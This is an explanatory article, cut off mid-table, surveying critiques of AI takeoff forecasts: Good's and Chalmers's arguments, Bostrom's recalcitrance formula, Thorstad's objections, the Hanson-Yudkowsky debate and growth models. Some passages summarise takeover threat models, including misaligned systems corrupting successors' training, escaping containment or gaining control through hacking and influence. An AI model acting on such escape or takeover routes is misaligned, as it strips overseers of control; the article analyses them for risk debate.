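# Is the singularity debate exaggerating risk? Critiques of AI takeoff forecasts

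## What takeoff forecasts claim and what it would mean to exaggerate

A takeoff forecast predicts how artificial intelligence (AI) will go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and how long that transition, called the takeoff, will last. A fast takeoff would last months or a few years, while a slow one would last decades. The most disputed forecasts predict a fast takeoff, in which AI systems soon do most of the work of improving AI, progress then speeds up sharply, and a catastrophe for humanity could follow. Critics reply that the forecasters extend trends beyond their evidence and rely on premises nobody has verified. Defenders answer that the evidence is growing and that even an unlikely catastrophe deserves preparation.

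In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine before the end of the twentieth century. The word "singularity" comes from a conversation with John von Neumann that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam reported in the 1950s. They discussed technology approaching "some essential singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Von Neumann seems to have had ordinary technical progress in mind. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge connected the word to Good's machine. He used it for the arrival of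 superhuman intelligence, the point where existing models of the future stop working, and expected that arrival between 2005 and 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil then popularized the term in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and a 2024 sequel.

### Five claims in a row

A takeoff forecast combines claims that can be true or false independently. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) lists self-improvement, superintelligence and the transformation of the world. He observes that each includes both a view about direction and a view about speed and scale. It also helps to separate out acceleration and loss of control, which makes five claims.

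Takeoff forecasts start with AI systems taking over the research that produces better AI systems. When the better systems do that research better still, the process is called recursive self-improvement. In a modest sense, it has begun. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the AI company Anthropic on how much of its research and development AI carried out while people gave only broad oversight. The share was 1% in March 2026 and had reached 26% by August. Whether this counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord counts any case where AI helps to build AI, even if people still do almost all the work. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes a weak form, which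 improves performance within a fixed framework, from a strong form, which improves the capacity to improve, and finds no deployed system that has convincingly reached the strong form. Commenting on Anthropic's figures in 2026, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan distinguished between delegating a task, automating it, automating a whole process and making faster progress, and argued that none of these amounts to recursive self-improvement.

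The next claim is that progress accelerates, and discussions of it confuse labour uplift with acceleration of progress. Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it. Acceleration of progress is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than in an earlier reference period. It is the smaller of the two because research needs more than labour. Suppose a project's time is split equally between human work and waiting for computers to finish experiments. An AI that makes the human work ten times faster shortens the project to 55% of its original length, so the whole project goes only 1.8 times faster. Chan and colleagues name four frictions of this general sort: diminishing returns to research, limited computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take time, such as training runs of three months or more.

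Even a measured acceleration in AI progress may be the result of AI companies buying more chips and hiring more people. Self-sustaining acceleration is a stricter notion, in which AI technology grows faster as it improves while outside inputs such as hardware and human staff stay fixed. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement strong enough that progress keeps accelerating. Chan and colleagues describe it by its result, years of advances in months or less, and treat self-sustaining acceleration as a necessary condition for an explosion that runs on better software alone.

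The third claim is that superintelligence follows, meaning AI far better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) sets a higher standard, a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem. Progress could accelerate and still stall before AI meets either standard. Ord lists several possible limits, including training data that lack information about whole domains and a neural network design whose best version falls far short of what the same hardware could support.

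Takeoff forecasts also assume that advanced AI would change the world quickly. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe this prospect as "a century in a decade". Chan and colleagues take that prospect seriously but concede that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because someone would still have to run the experiments, build supply chains for unusual materials and satisfy regulators.

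The last claim is that humans may lose control of such systems, or that the systems may kill them. Unlike the other four, which concern what AI can do, this claim concerns how AI would behave. Chan and colleagues worry that misaligned systems, which have aims their developers did not intend, might corrupt the training of their successors or escape the environments meant to contain them. They place human extinction at the extreme end of a range of outcomes. They also expect the same acceleration to produce medical cures, so the last claim does not follow from the earlier ones.

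### Three shapes of growth

Much of the argument about acceleration concerns the shape of the growth curve. A quantity that grows linearly gains the same amount every year. One that grows exponentially gains the same percentage every year, so it doubles at regular intervals. One that grows hyperbolically gains a higher percentage as it gets larger, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

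Ord uses an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 considered AI researchers running on computers whose speed they kept doubling. Each doubling makes the researchers twice as fast, so the next one takes half as long. If the first takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months. The table compares this with a linear and an exponential quantity that start from the same level and also reach 2 after two years.

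| Years elapsed | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 2.75 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | no finite value |

An exponential curve has a finite value on every date, however steep it becomes. In the hyperbolic column, however, the doublings take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, which add up to exactly four, so infinitely many doublings fit in before the end of the fourth year. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, and only the hyperbolic curve has one among the three shapes. Genewein and colleagues note that in everyday use "the Singularity" has come to mean the outcome of a rapid takeoff, whatever the curve behind it.

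Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects growth to reach an infinite value, and shows that a true singularity is harder to reach than the usual equations imply. Monthly growth that rises from 10% to 20% to 30%, and so on, could continue forever without becoming infinite on any date. A true singularity also requires the time between an AI system and its improved successor to shrink towards zero quickly enough. That is very unlikely because training runs and chip factories take time. Ord found that Kurzweil also thought a mathematical singularity improbable.

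Showing that AI progress can't become infinite does little to refute takeoff forecasts. Chan and colleagues work through a case in which AI has fully automated AI research and neither computing power nor data limits progress. Under their central estimates, which are highly uncertain, the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today. If the pattern continued indefinitely, it would reach infinity at about 19 months. Chan and colleagues reject that outcome as physically impossible, but their warning doesn't depend on it, because everything that worries them happens about two months earlier.

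### What multiplication does to a long argument

The obvious way to check five claims in a row is to multiply their probabilities. If a careful reader gives each claim an 80% chance, to use an invented figure, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The conclusion is then less likely than not even though each claim is likely, so the plausibility of each part doesn't establish that the whole is plausible.

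But the multiplication is right only if each 80% is the chance of that step given that all the earlier ones have happened. People usually estimate each step by itself, even though the steps have causes in common. If AI research proves easy to automate, that is some reason to expect acceleration, and acceleration is some reason to expect superintelligence. If the first step has an 80% chance and each later one has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the product is 65%. If a single unknown fact settled all five steps together, the joint probability would be 80%. Five separate estimates of 80% are compatible with any joint probability from zero to 80%. The number of steps is also partly a matter of choice. Someone who used Narayanan's finer divisions and still gave each step 80% out of habit would get a much smaller product from the same facts.

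The product also measures only one path to disaster, and there may be several. Superintelligence might arrive without an explosion, since recursive improvement is only one of four pathways that Genewein and colleagues describe, alongside further scaling, new kinds of algorithm and large collectives of AI agents. Disaster might also come without superintelligence. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, writes that an agent with enough control can do great damage without much intelligence. The paper breaks fast catastrophe into six conditions, running from the existence of a superintelligent agent through its acquisition of knowledge and control to its misuse of them. Luuk doubts that intelligence alone can speed up physical experiments, but still finds three routes through the conditions. In the first, a dangerous system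 already exists and only a narrow authorisation barrier protects it. In the second, every decisive step is digital, so trial and error runs quickly. The third needs new physical technology, and slow testing breaks the chain there.

If, in the invented example, other routes still lead to disaster in a tenth of the 67% of cases where the chain fails, the total probability of disaster rises from 33% to about 39%. Both sides of the dispute can cite such routes, because they raise the probability of catastrophe and reduce the intelligence explosion's share of it.

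### Three charges under one word

Someone who calls takeoff forecasts exaggerated may mean that their probabilities are too high, that their dates are too early, or that they get too much attention. Evidence for one of these charges may not support the others.

A forecast can be accused of exaggerating a probability only if it gives one, and often it doesn't. Chan and colleagues write that automation "could" trigger an explosion. Such wording can become stronger when others report it. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, a report on the paper for the news site Axios, wrote that Chan and colleagues warn that self-improving models "will create" one, though the same article explained that they regard it as far from certain. When a forecaster does give a figure, such as 20%, no single outcome can prove it wrong, but two other kinds of evidence bear on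 it. One is measurement of the separate links in the argument, such as how much computing power AI experiments need and how quickly returns to research diminish. AI companies hold much of this data, which is why Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making them report it. The other is the forecaster's record on many settled questions, including whether events rated at 20% happened about one time in five.

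Dates are easier to check, at least when the forecaster states them clearly. Vinge's window ends in 2030. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by the same year and defends the claim in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). Other dates are harder to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months. Because the takeover is only "potential", a year without one would not refute him. Until a date arrives, the evidence consists of trends. The most cited trend tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete with a stated reliability, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Chan and colleagues extend this trend to suggest that AI will handle research projects of several months by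 mid-2028. A critic has to show that the trend will not continue, or that the test tasks poorly represent real research. If the date passes without the event, the forecaster was wrong about the date, but the event may still happen later. A forecaster who keeps moving the date, though, gives people reason to doubt the method.

Another question is how long a takeoff would last, and the terms used to describe this have changed in meaning. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a fast takeoff as one that takes "minutes, hours, or days", and Luuk's argument is about a takeoff of roughly that length. Good evidence against a takeoff in a weekend may not be evidence against one that lasts two years.

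A different complaint is that the intelligence explosion gets too much attention. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) reports that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco centres on an intelligence explosion, and he increasingly doubts that this is the right discussion to have. He could hold that view whatever probability he gave the explosion. The usual tool for such questions is expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of losing 1,000 lives has the same expected loss as the certain loss of 10, so a small probability can justify a good deal of effort. Even a large probability may not justify effort that would achieve nothing or would prevent more harm elsewhere. Assessing the complaint therefore requires comparative evidence about how much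 money and official time the other dangers of AI receive, and how much harm an extra unit of either would prevent.

People combine the charges in different ways. Williams, for example, accepts that the forecasters are right about direction but suspects they are wrong about speed and scale. Williams still thinks the chance that they are right about everything should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

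## The philosophical argument for an intelligence explosion

The oldest case for a takeoff uses reasoning alone, without data about AI systems. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) argued that an ultraintelligent machine would by definition be better than any human at designing machines. Since humans designed it, it could design something better than itself. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and that people would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Many quotations of the passage omit this condition, though Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes it. Good favoured building the machine and believed that human survival depended on doing so early.

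Good's definition guarantees one improvement but not a long series of them, because each machine might improve on the last by a smaller margin. At a talk in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience presented the philosopher David Chalmers with a parallel argument, which he recounts in *The Singularity: A Reply* (Chalmers, 2012). A "superteacher" surpasses every existing teacher at teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. That sounds wrong, perhaps because nobody knows how to train a superteacher, or because a teacher who is 10% better doesn't produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. Anyone who accepts Good's argument has to explain why designing AI is different.

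### Three premises and a proportionality thesis

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restates Good's argument as explicit premises so that critics must say which one they reject. He distinguishes human-level AI from AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and from AI++, which is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that human-level AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades after that, and AI++ within further decades. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", meaning that no disaster, lack of interest or deliberate prevention stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build other intelligent systems. Chalmers kept the dates loose deliberately. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI before 2040, but he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

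Chalmers supports the premise about human-level AI in two ways. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have it, should do so faster. Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out a gap in the evolutionary argument. Even if intelligence evolved on almost no planets, intelligent beings would still find themselves on one where it had, so our existence doesn't show that it evolves easily. Chalmers later gave that argument a secondary role. Neither argument depends on whether machines can be conscious, because he measures intelligence by behaviour.

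Chalmers argues that people will reach AI+ by improving whatever method first produces human-level AI. Not every method can be improved in this way. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children, and simulating an average brain more accurately doesn't make it more intelligent. Machine learning can be improved, since engineers can refine the algorithm or extend the training. It would be a strange coincidence if evolution had just reached the limit of intelligence, although a critic could argue that humans are already near it.

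The step from AI+ to AI++ is much harder to defend. It relies on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can build a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself. Chalmers also describes how the thesis might fail, with a 10% gain leading to a gain of 5% and then 2.5%. The table shows both cases from a starting level of 1.

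| Generation | Gain of 10% every time | Gain halves every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 |
| 50 | 117 | 1.21 |

If each generation gains 10%, intelligence passes 100 times its starting level in the 49th generation and keeps growing without limit. If the gain halves each generation (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), intelligence levels off near 1.21 times its starting level. But diminishing returns don't always create a ceiling. If the gain is 10% divided by the number of the generation (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), intelligence grows without limit, though the first doubling takes more than 600 generations. The outcome therefore depends on how quickly returns diminish, and neither Good's reasoning nor the observation that returns diminish establishes that rate.

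The speed of an intelligence explosion also depends on how long each generation takes. Forty-nine generations would be a gradual change if each took a year, but would fit within a year if each took a week. The proportionality thesis does not specify timing, and Chalmers bases the speed on a separate assumption that the machine designers will run on much faster hardware than brains.

It is also unclear what "10% more intelligent" means. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic scale, where 10, 100 and 1,000 become 1, 2 and 3. He offers a version that replaces general intelligence with any ability, such as programming, that lets systems with more of it build systems with still more. Abilities that people care about must also grow along with it. The thesis does not have to hold forever, since a hundred generations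 might be enough.

### Improvement as a rate

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom replaced the series of generations with a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the amount of this weighted effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. The formula is therefore true by definition, just as speed is distance divided by time. The disagreement is about how the two quantities change.

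Bostrom expects optimisation power to rise, first because success will attract money and people, and later because the system will work on itself. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to his chapter, explains what he calls the crossover, the point beyond which the system's own work drives most of its improvement. The guide's example shows that an ordinary tool is far from that point. If Google made its search engine 10% faster and its staff spent 0.5% of their working time on searches, they would save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement would arrive only 1.0005 times faster.

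Bostrom also gives a numerical illustration. Outside effort alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months. At the crossover, the system adds an equal effort of its own, which then grows with its intelligence. Recalcitrance, the effort needed per unit of intelligence gained, halves each time intelligence doubles. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) reports in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that, under these assumptions, the first doubling takes 7.5 months, a thousandfold gain takes 17.9 months, and intelligence approaches infinity at 18 months. The table uses a starting intelligence of 1 and changes only the assumption about recalcitrance.

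| Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | Level after 18 months | Level after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in inverse proportion | no finite value | no finite value |
| Stays constant | 3 | about 200 |
| Rises in proportion | 2.1 | 7 |

Growth is exponential if recalcitrance (the difficulty of making the system more intelligent) stays constant, but close to linear if recalcitrance rises in proportion to the system's intelligence. The system improves itself in both cases, so self-improvement alone doesn't produce an explosion.

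### Reasons to doubt explosive growth

Thorstad disputes only the growth assumptions. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He rejects the hypothesis that self-improving machines will become several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people through a long period of accelerating growth. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, so most defenders assume faster than exponential growth. World population once grew faster than exponentially, and a famous model from 1960 extended the curve to an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations has projected that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

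He gives five reasons for doubt, beginning with the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He means that the hypothesis starts out improbable, so only strong evidence can make it credible. This argument sets a standard of proof rather than a limit on AI, and it will persuade only those who share the low starting probability. Weaker versions of the hypothesis are also less extraordinary. Chan and colleagues worry about AI progress becoming ten times as fast within a year and a half, which requires far less growth than a machine as far beyond us as we are beyond mice.

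Thorstad next argues that good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones have been found. AI may be better than people at finding ideas, but it doesn't create a new supply of easy ones. A fixed amount of research will therefore probably produce slower progress over time. But AI also increases the amount of research, and only estimates of the two effects can show which is stronger.

Thorstad's third reason is bottlenecks. If nine tenths of a process can become faster and the remaining tenth can't, the whole process can run at most ten times faster. This limit follows from arithmetic, provided that the remaining tenth can never be sped up. But Thorstad writes in one place that a single bottleneck is enough to "slow growth" and in another that it is enough to "halt an intelligence explosion". A tenfold limit would end the acceleration, but only after AI research had begun to fit a decade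 of progress into a year. For the speed-up to stay below twofold, AI would have to be unable to speed up at least half of the work.

Physical constraints are the clearest reason that no process can grow forever. Chips overheat, new factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times the diameter of an atom. Chalmers agrees that there are limits, but replies that human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near them. The constraints therefore rule out infinite growth but not AI++, unless someone can show that the limits are low.

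Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, where exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. He adds that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown at the same rate, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which he expects many readers to find implausible.

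This is his most important empirical point, but it also depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 means about a hundred to one. Linear growth in ratings is therefore exponential growth in the odds of winning. Thorstad invites defenders to propose another measure that grows exponentially, and wrote in 2024 that nobody had offered a plausible one. The time horizon is now a candidate, but its growth has depended on rapidly increasing computing power, so an exponential trend in it doesn't show that a fixed amount of effort produces ever larger improvements.

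### The evidence behind the two arguments

Thorstad finds that Chalmers and Bostrom lack the strong evidence for explosive growth that would largely answer these doubts. Chalmers defends the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that a relatively small difference in design ability made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't establish what would happen over many generations. He also objects that Chalmers moves between intelligence and design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Restating the example purely in terms of design ability doesn't fix the problem, because it isn't obvious that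 Turing's machines could design anything.

These objections show that Chalmers lacks a proof of the thesis, though he had claimed only "some plausibility" for it. But they don't establish that returns to AI design will fall fast enough to prevent AI++.

Thorstad then examines Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. He thinks refining an existing brain simulation, training on more text, and buying more hardware are likely to bring improvements, but ones too small to produce an explosion. A system that absorbs the whole Library of Congress will gain something, but humanity already has the library. *Superintelligence 6* contains the related criticism that developers would probably have used up such gains on the way to human level. Bostrom also suggests that a single software insight might complete a superintelligence, or that general reasoning might suddenly become the main source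 of progress. Thorstad grants that both could happen but finds no evidence that either will.

The remaining argument is historical. Bostrom asks readers to suppose that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which he says is in line with Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistor counts) and advances in software. Thorstad points out that the effort wasn't constant, because the research needed for each doubling of hardware rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and that transistor counts don't measure intelligence.

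The correction about effort weakens the argument less than it seems to, because recalcitrance is effort per unit gained, not effort per doubling. If transistor counts doubled every two years, a doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors as one in 1971. It took 18 times the effort, so recalcitrance, measured in transistors, fell about 160,000-fold. In Bostrom's formula, that is still steep enough for hyperbolic growth. Thorstad's objection therefore depends on his claim that intelligence grows far more slowly than hardware. If each doubling of hardware adds only a fixed amount of intelligence, then recalcitrance measured in intelligence rose 18-fold, and the historical case for an explosion fails.

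### Burdens of proof and slower dangers

Thorstad places the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion, while Chalmers thinks both sides share it. Opponents must say which obstacle they expect, and proponents must argue that no obstacle will stop the process. The obstacle might be structural, such as diminishing returns. It might be a failure of correlation, in which programming ability explodes but the ability to do science or win wars doesn't. Or systems might have the capacity for an explosion but never use it, because of a disaster, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build. Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but that motives were the most likely to prevent an explosion. Humans might forbid the next generation of machines, or the machines might see no advantage in creating their successors.

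Chalmers also has a fallback argument that doesn't need the proportionality thesis. Even if no algorithm could greatly exceed human intelligence, machines could think faster and work in larger numbers. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. This argument avoids the problem of diminishing returns to intelligence but not the bottlenecks, because much of the Manhattan Project consisted of building plants to produce uranium and plutonium, which faster thinking alone wouldn't have built.

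How much proof is necessary also depends on how the conclusion will be used. Chalmers wrote that even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it. Thorstad argues against "substantial confidence" in the hypothesis but gives no figure, so a reader could accept his argument and still agree with Chalmers that the possibility deserves that much study.

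Thorstad concludes that people who hope to upload their minds after a singularity have less reason to pay for brain preservation now, and that governments have less reason to hurry with windfall clauses, which would bind AI companies to share extreme profits. He also says the hypothesis helped move charitable money from global health towards preventing AI catastrophe. The best-known argument for such a catastrophe, which he attributes to Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, relies on an intelligence explosion to give one system an overwhelming lead. Without the explosion, both the lead and the system's extraordinary powers need another explanation.

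Some researchers reply that AI could be dangerous without an intelligence explosion. Thorstad commends their attempts to show this, including a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that relies on more ordinary powers such as hacking, money, social influence and access to weapons. But he thinks these arguments face additional difficulties. Slower progress gives competitors and governments time to react. Less powerful systems might do terrible damage without being able to destroy humanity, since even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of that. And if the danger is distant, later generations may have more money and knowledge to deal with it.

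The severity hurdle is serious for predictions of extinction but doesn't apply to lesser disasters. The distance hurdle rests on a confusion between how long a transition lasts and when it starts. A ten-year takeoff could already have begun, in which case its dangers would be close even though it was slow.

### One project or the whole economy

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began a debate on a blog in 2008 and continued it in person in 2011, mainly over whether competitors would have time to react. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchanges. Yudkowsky pictured a small team building "a brain in a box in a basement" that then rewrites itself until it outgrows the rest of the world. Hanson compared this to an imaginary company, UberTool, which secretly uses its tools to make better tools until it can dominate most industries.

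Hanson's closest real example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who planned in 1962 to build a rapidly improving set of computer tools. In 1968 his team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He found the same pattern in economic history. Early farmers displaced some of their neighbours, but about as many copied them, and the first industrial regions gained an advantage without taking over the world.

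Yudkowsky answered that all this progress happened with the same human brain. Writing and science gave brains better methods, but nobody could use the results to redesign the brain. An AI that could rewrite its own design would not have this limit, so he thought past growth curves were a poor guide to its progress. Hanson objected that this theory was new and untested and fitted history badly, since so few people could write that writing can hardly have caused farming.

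The AI researcher François Chollet sided with Hanson in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so a better brain alone achieves little. He also argued that civilisation, which produces new technology, already improves itself recursively without exploding, and that exponentially growing effort in science has brought roughly linear progress. This is good evidence against an explosion driven by a lone genius, but weaker evidence against one driven by millions of AI researchers who can use civilisation's tools and knowledge. Yudkowsky's point about the unchanged brain also applies to Chollet's historical examples.

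In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restated the dispute as a question about returns on reinvested intelligence. He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, where each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. The reaction took two minutes to double because a small share of the neutrons arrived late. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached the same ratio, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. A tiny difference in returns can therefore determine whether people are able to supervise a process. As evidence of high returns in AI, Yudkowsky cited human evolution, which didn't need exponentially more time for each gain in intelligence. He called his summary of that evidence "incredibly oversimplified", and asked each side to write down return curves that historical data could refute.

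Gradual, shared growth could still be fast. In Hanson's forecasts, as Yudkowsky describes them, machine intelligence would make the world economy double within months. The two men disagreed mostly about whether one project would end up in control. Today's leading AI systems depend on enormous data centres and international supply chains, which fits Hanson's view better than the idea of a small, isolated project taking over. But a leading company might still pull away once its own systems did most of its research. In the 2011 debate, Hanson said a sudden local explosion had "a small chance that's worth looking into and protecting against".

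### Premises open to measurement

Good and Chalmers had no automated AI research to observe, but several of Thorstad's premises have since become at least partly measurable. Bottlenecks should appear as a gap between labour uplift and the acceleration of progress, a gap that the evaluation organisation METR tried to measure at Anthropic in 2026. Economists can estimate how quickly AI ideas become harder to find by comparing growth in research effort with improvements in algorithms. Researchers can also plot performance against computing power, although they still need a unit in which "a thousand times more intelligent" means something. Thorstad suggests using Chollet's later definition of intelligence, which concerns how efficiently a system acquires new skills, together with Chollet's set of reasoning puzzles. But a puzzle score can't exceed 100%, so it couldn't show growth of several orders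 of magnitude.

The proportionality thesis is harder to test. Researchers would have to give successive AI systems the same hardware, the same human help and the same task of building a successor, then compare how much each successor improved on its builder. Anthropic's figure for the share of its research that AI completes does not measure this, because that share could reach 100% even if each new system improved on the last by less.

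## Economic models of AI improving AI

Neither Good's argument nor Thorstad's reply establishes how quickly the returns to AI research diminish. Economists have a model in which that rate is a number that could in principle be estimated from data. Charles Jones published it in 1995 to explain why economic growth had stayed steady while the number of researchers multiplied. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to AI. In the paper, A stands for algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power, or compute, to train a model to a given level. Between 2019 and 2026, better methods cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of about 700, so by that measure A rose about 700-fold.

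### The threshold for acceleration

In Jones's model, the speed at which A improves depends on the number of researchers and on how high A already is:

improvement in A per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find.

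The exponents on L and A are elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If the elasticity with respect to A is 0.5, then quadrupling A doubles the yearly improvement. But A is now four times as large, so its percentage growth rate halves, even though past discoveries are helping. With a fixed number of researchers, growth accelerates on its own only if the elasticity is greater than 1, because only then does the growth rate rise along with A. At exactly 1, growth is exponential, and below 1, the growth rate gradually falls toward zero.

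Established industries don't meet the condition. A 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found an elasticity well below 1 in fields from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady growth required ever more research. Thorstad's argument from diminishing returns relies on the same pattern.

Crossing the threshold doesn't have to cause a sudden jump. Suppose the growth rate of A is proportional to A raised to a power equal to the elasticity minus 1. Each doubling then takes 0.87 times as long as the last if the power is +0.2, and 1.19 times as long if it is −0.25. The table shows how long repeated doublings of A take if the first takes 12 months.

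| Number of doublings | Power of +0.2 | Power of 0 | Power of −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 5 | 46 months | 60 months | 87 months |
| 10 | 70 months | 120 months | 295 months |
| 20 | 87 months | 240 months | 1,966 months |
| Infinitely many | 93 months | never | never |

Above the threshold, the successive doubling times add up to a finite total of about 93 months, or nearly eight years. The growth rate takes almost four years to double and about seven to reach ten times its starting value. The second doubling takes 10.4 months instead of 12, a difference an observer could easily mistake for noise. The case that worries Chan and colleagues moves much faster because its first doubling takes 4.5 months and its power is about +0.4.

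### AI as part of the research workforce

Jones's model takes the number of researchers as given. If AI can do the research as well as people can, the workforce depends on A, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Following Tom Davidson and colleagues, Ord assumes that the amount of AI labour equals compute multiplied by A. He shows that the exponent on A then rises from 1 − β to 1 + λ − β, so growth accelerates whenever λ is greater than β.

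Under full automation, progress can therefore speed up even as ideas keep getting harder to find, provided the workforce grows fast enough to compensate. With λ at 0.7, growth follows the +0.2 column of the table if β is 0.5 and the −0.25 column if β is 0.95. Ord points out that this is an explosion in the quantity of labour rather than in intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter.

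AI can create a feedback loop without replacing researchers. In the baseline model of Cunningham and colleagues, higher efficiency makes AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find the next efficiency improvement. The strength of this loop is the product of the elasticities of these two effects. Efficiency also affects further progress directly, and growth accelerates without outside help if the loop's strength and this direct effect add up to more than 1.

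Suppose, with invented figures, that the direct effect is 0.4, and that a 1% rise in A makes AI 1% more capable, which speeds up discovery by 0.3%. The total is 0.7, so growth still slows down even though AI contributes to discovery. If the same gain in capability sped up discovery by 0.7%, the total would be 1.1 and growth would accelerate. Whether humans still take part doesn't change either result, so full automation isn't necessary for acceleration, and it isn't sufficient if ideas become harder to find too quickly.

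### The dispute over compute

AI researchers also need compute to run their experiments. If the number of chips stays fixed while the AI workforce grows, the outcome depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which buyers raise their ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. The two inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve. The table shows the factor by which total research effort grows when compute stays fixed and the two inputs start with equal weight.

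| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | just under 2 | 2 |
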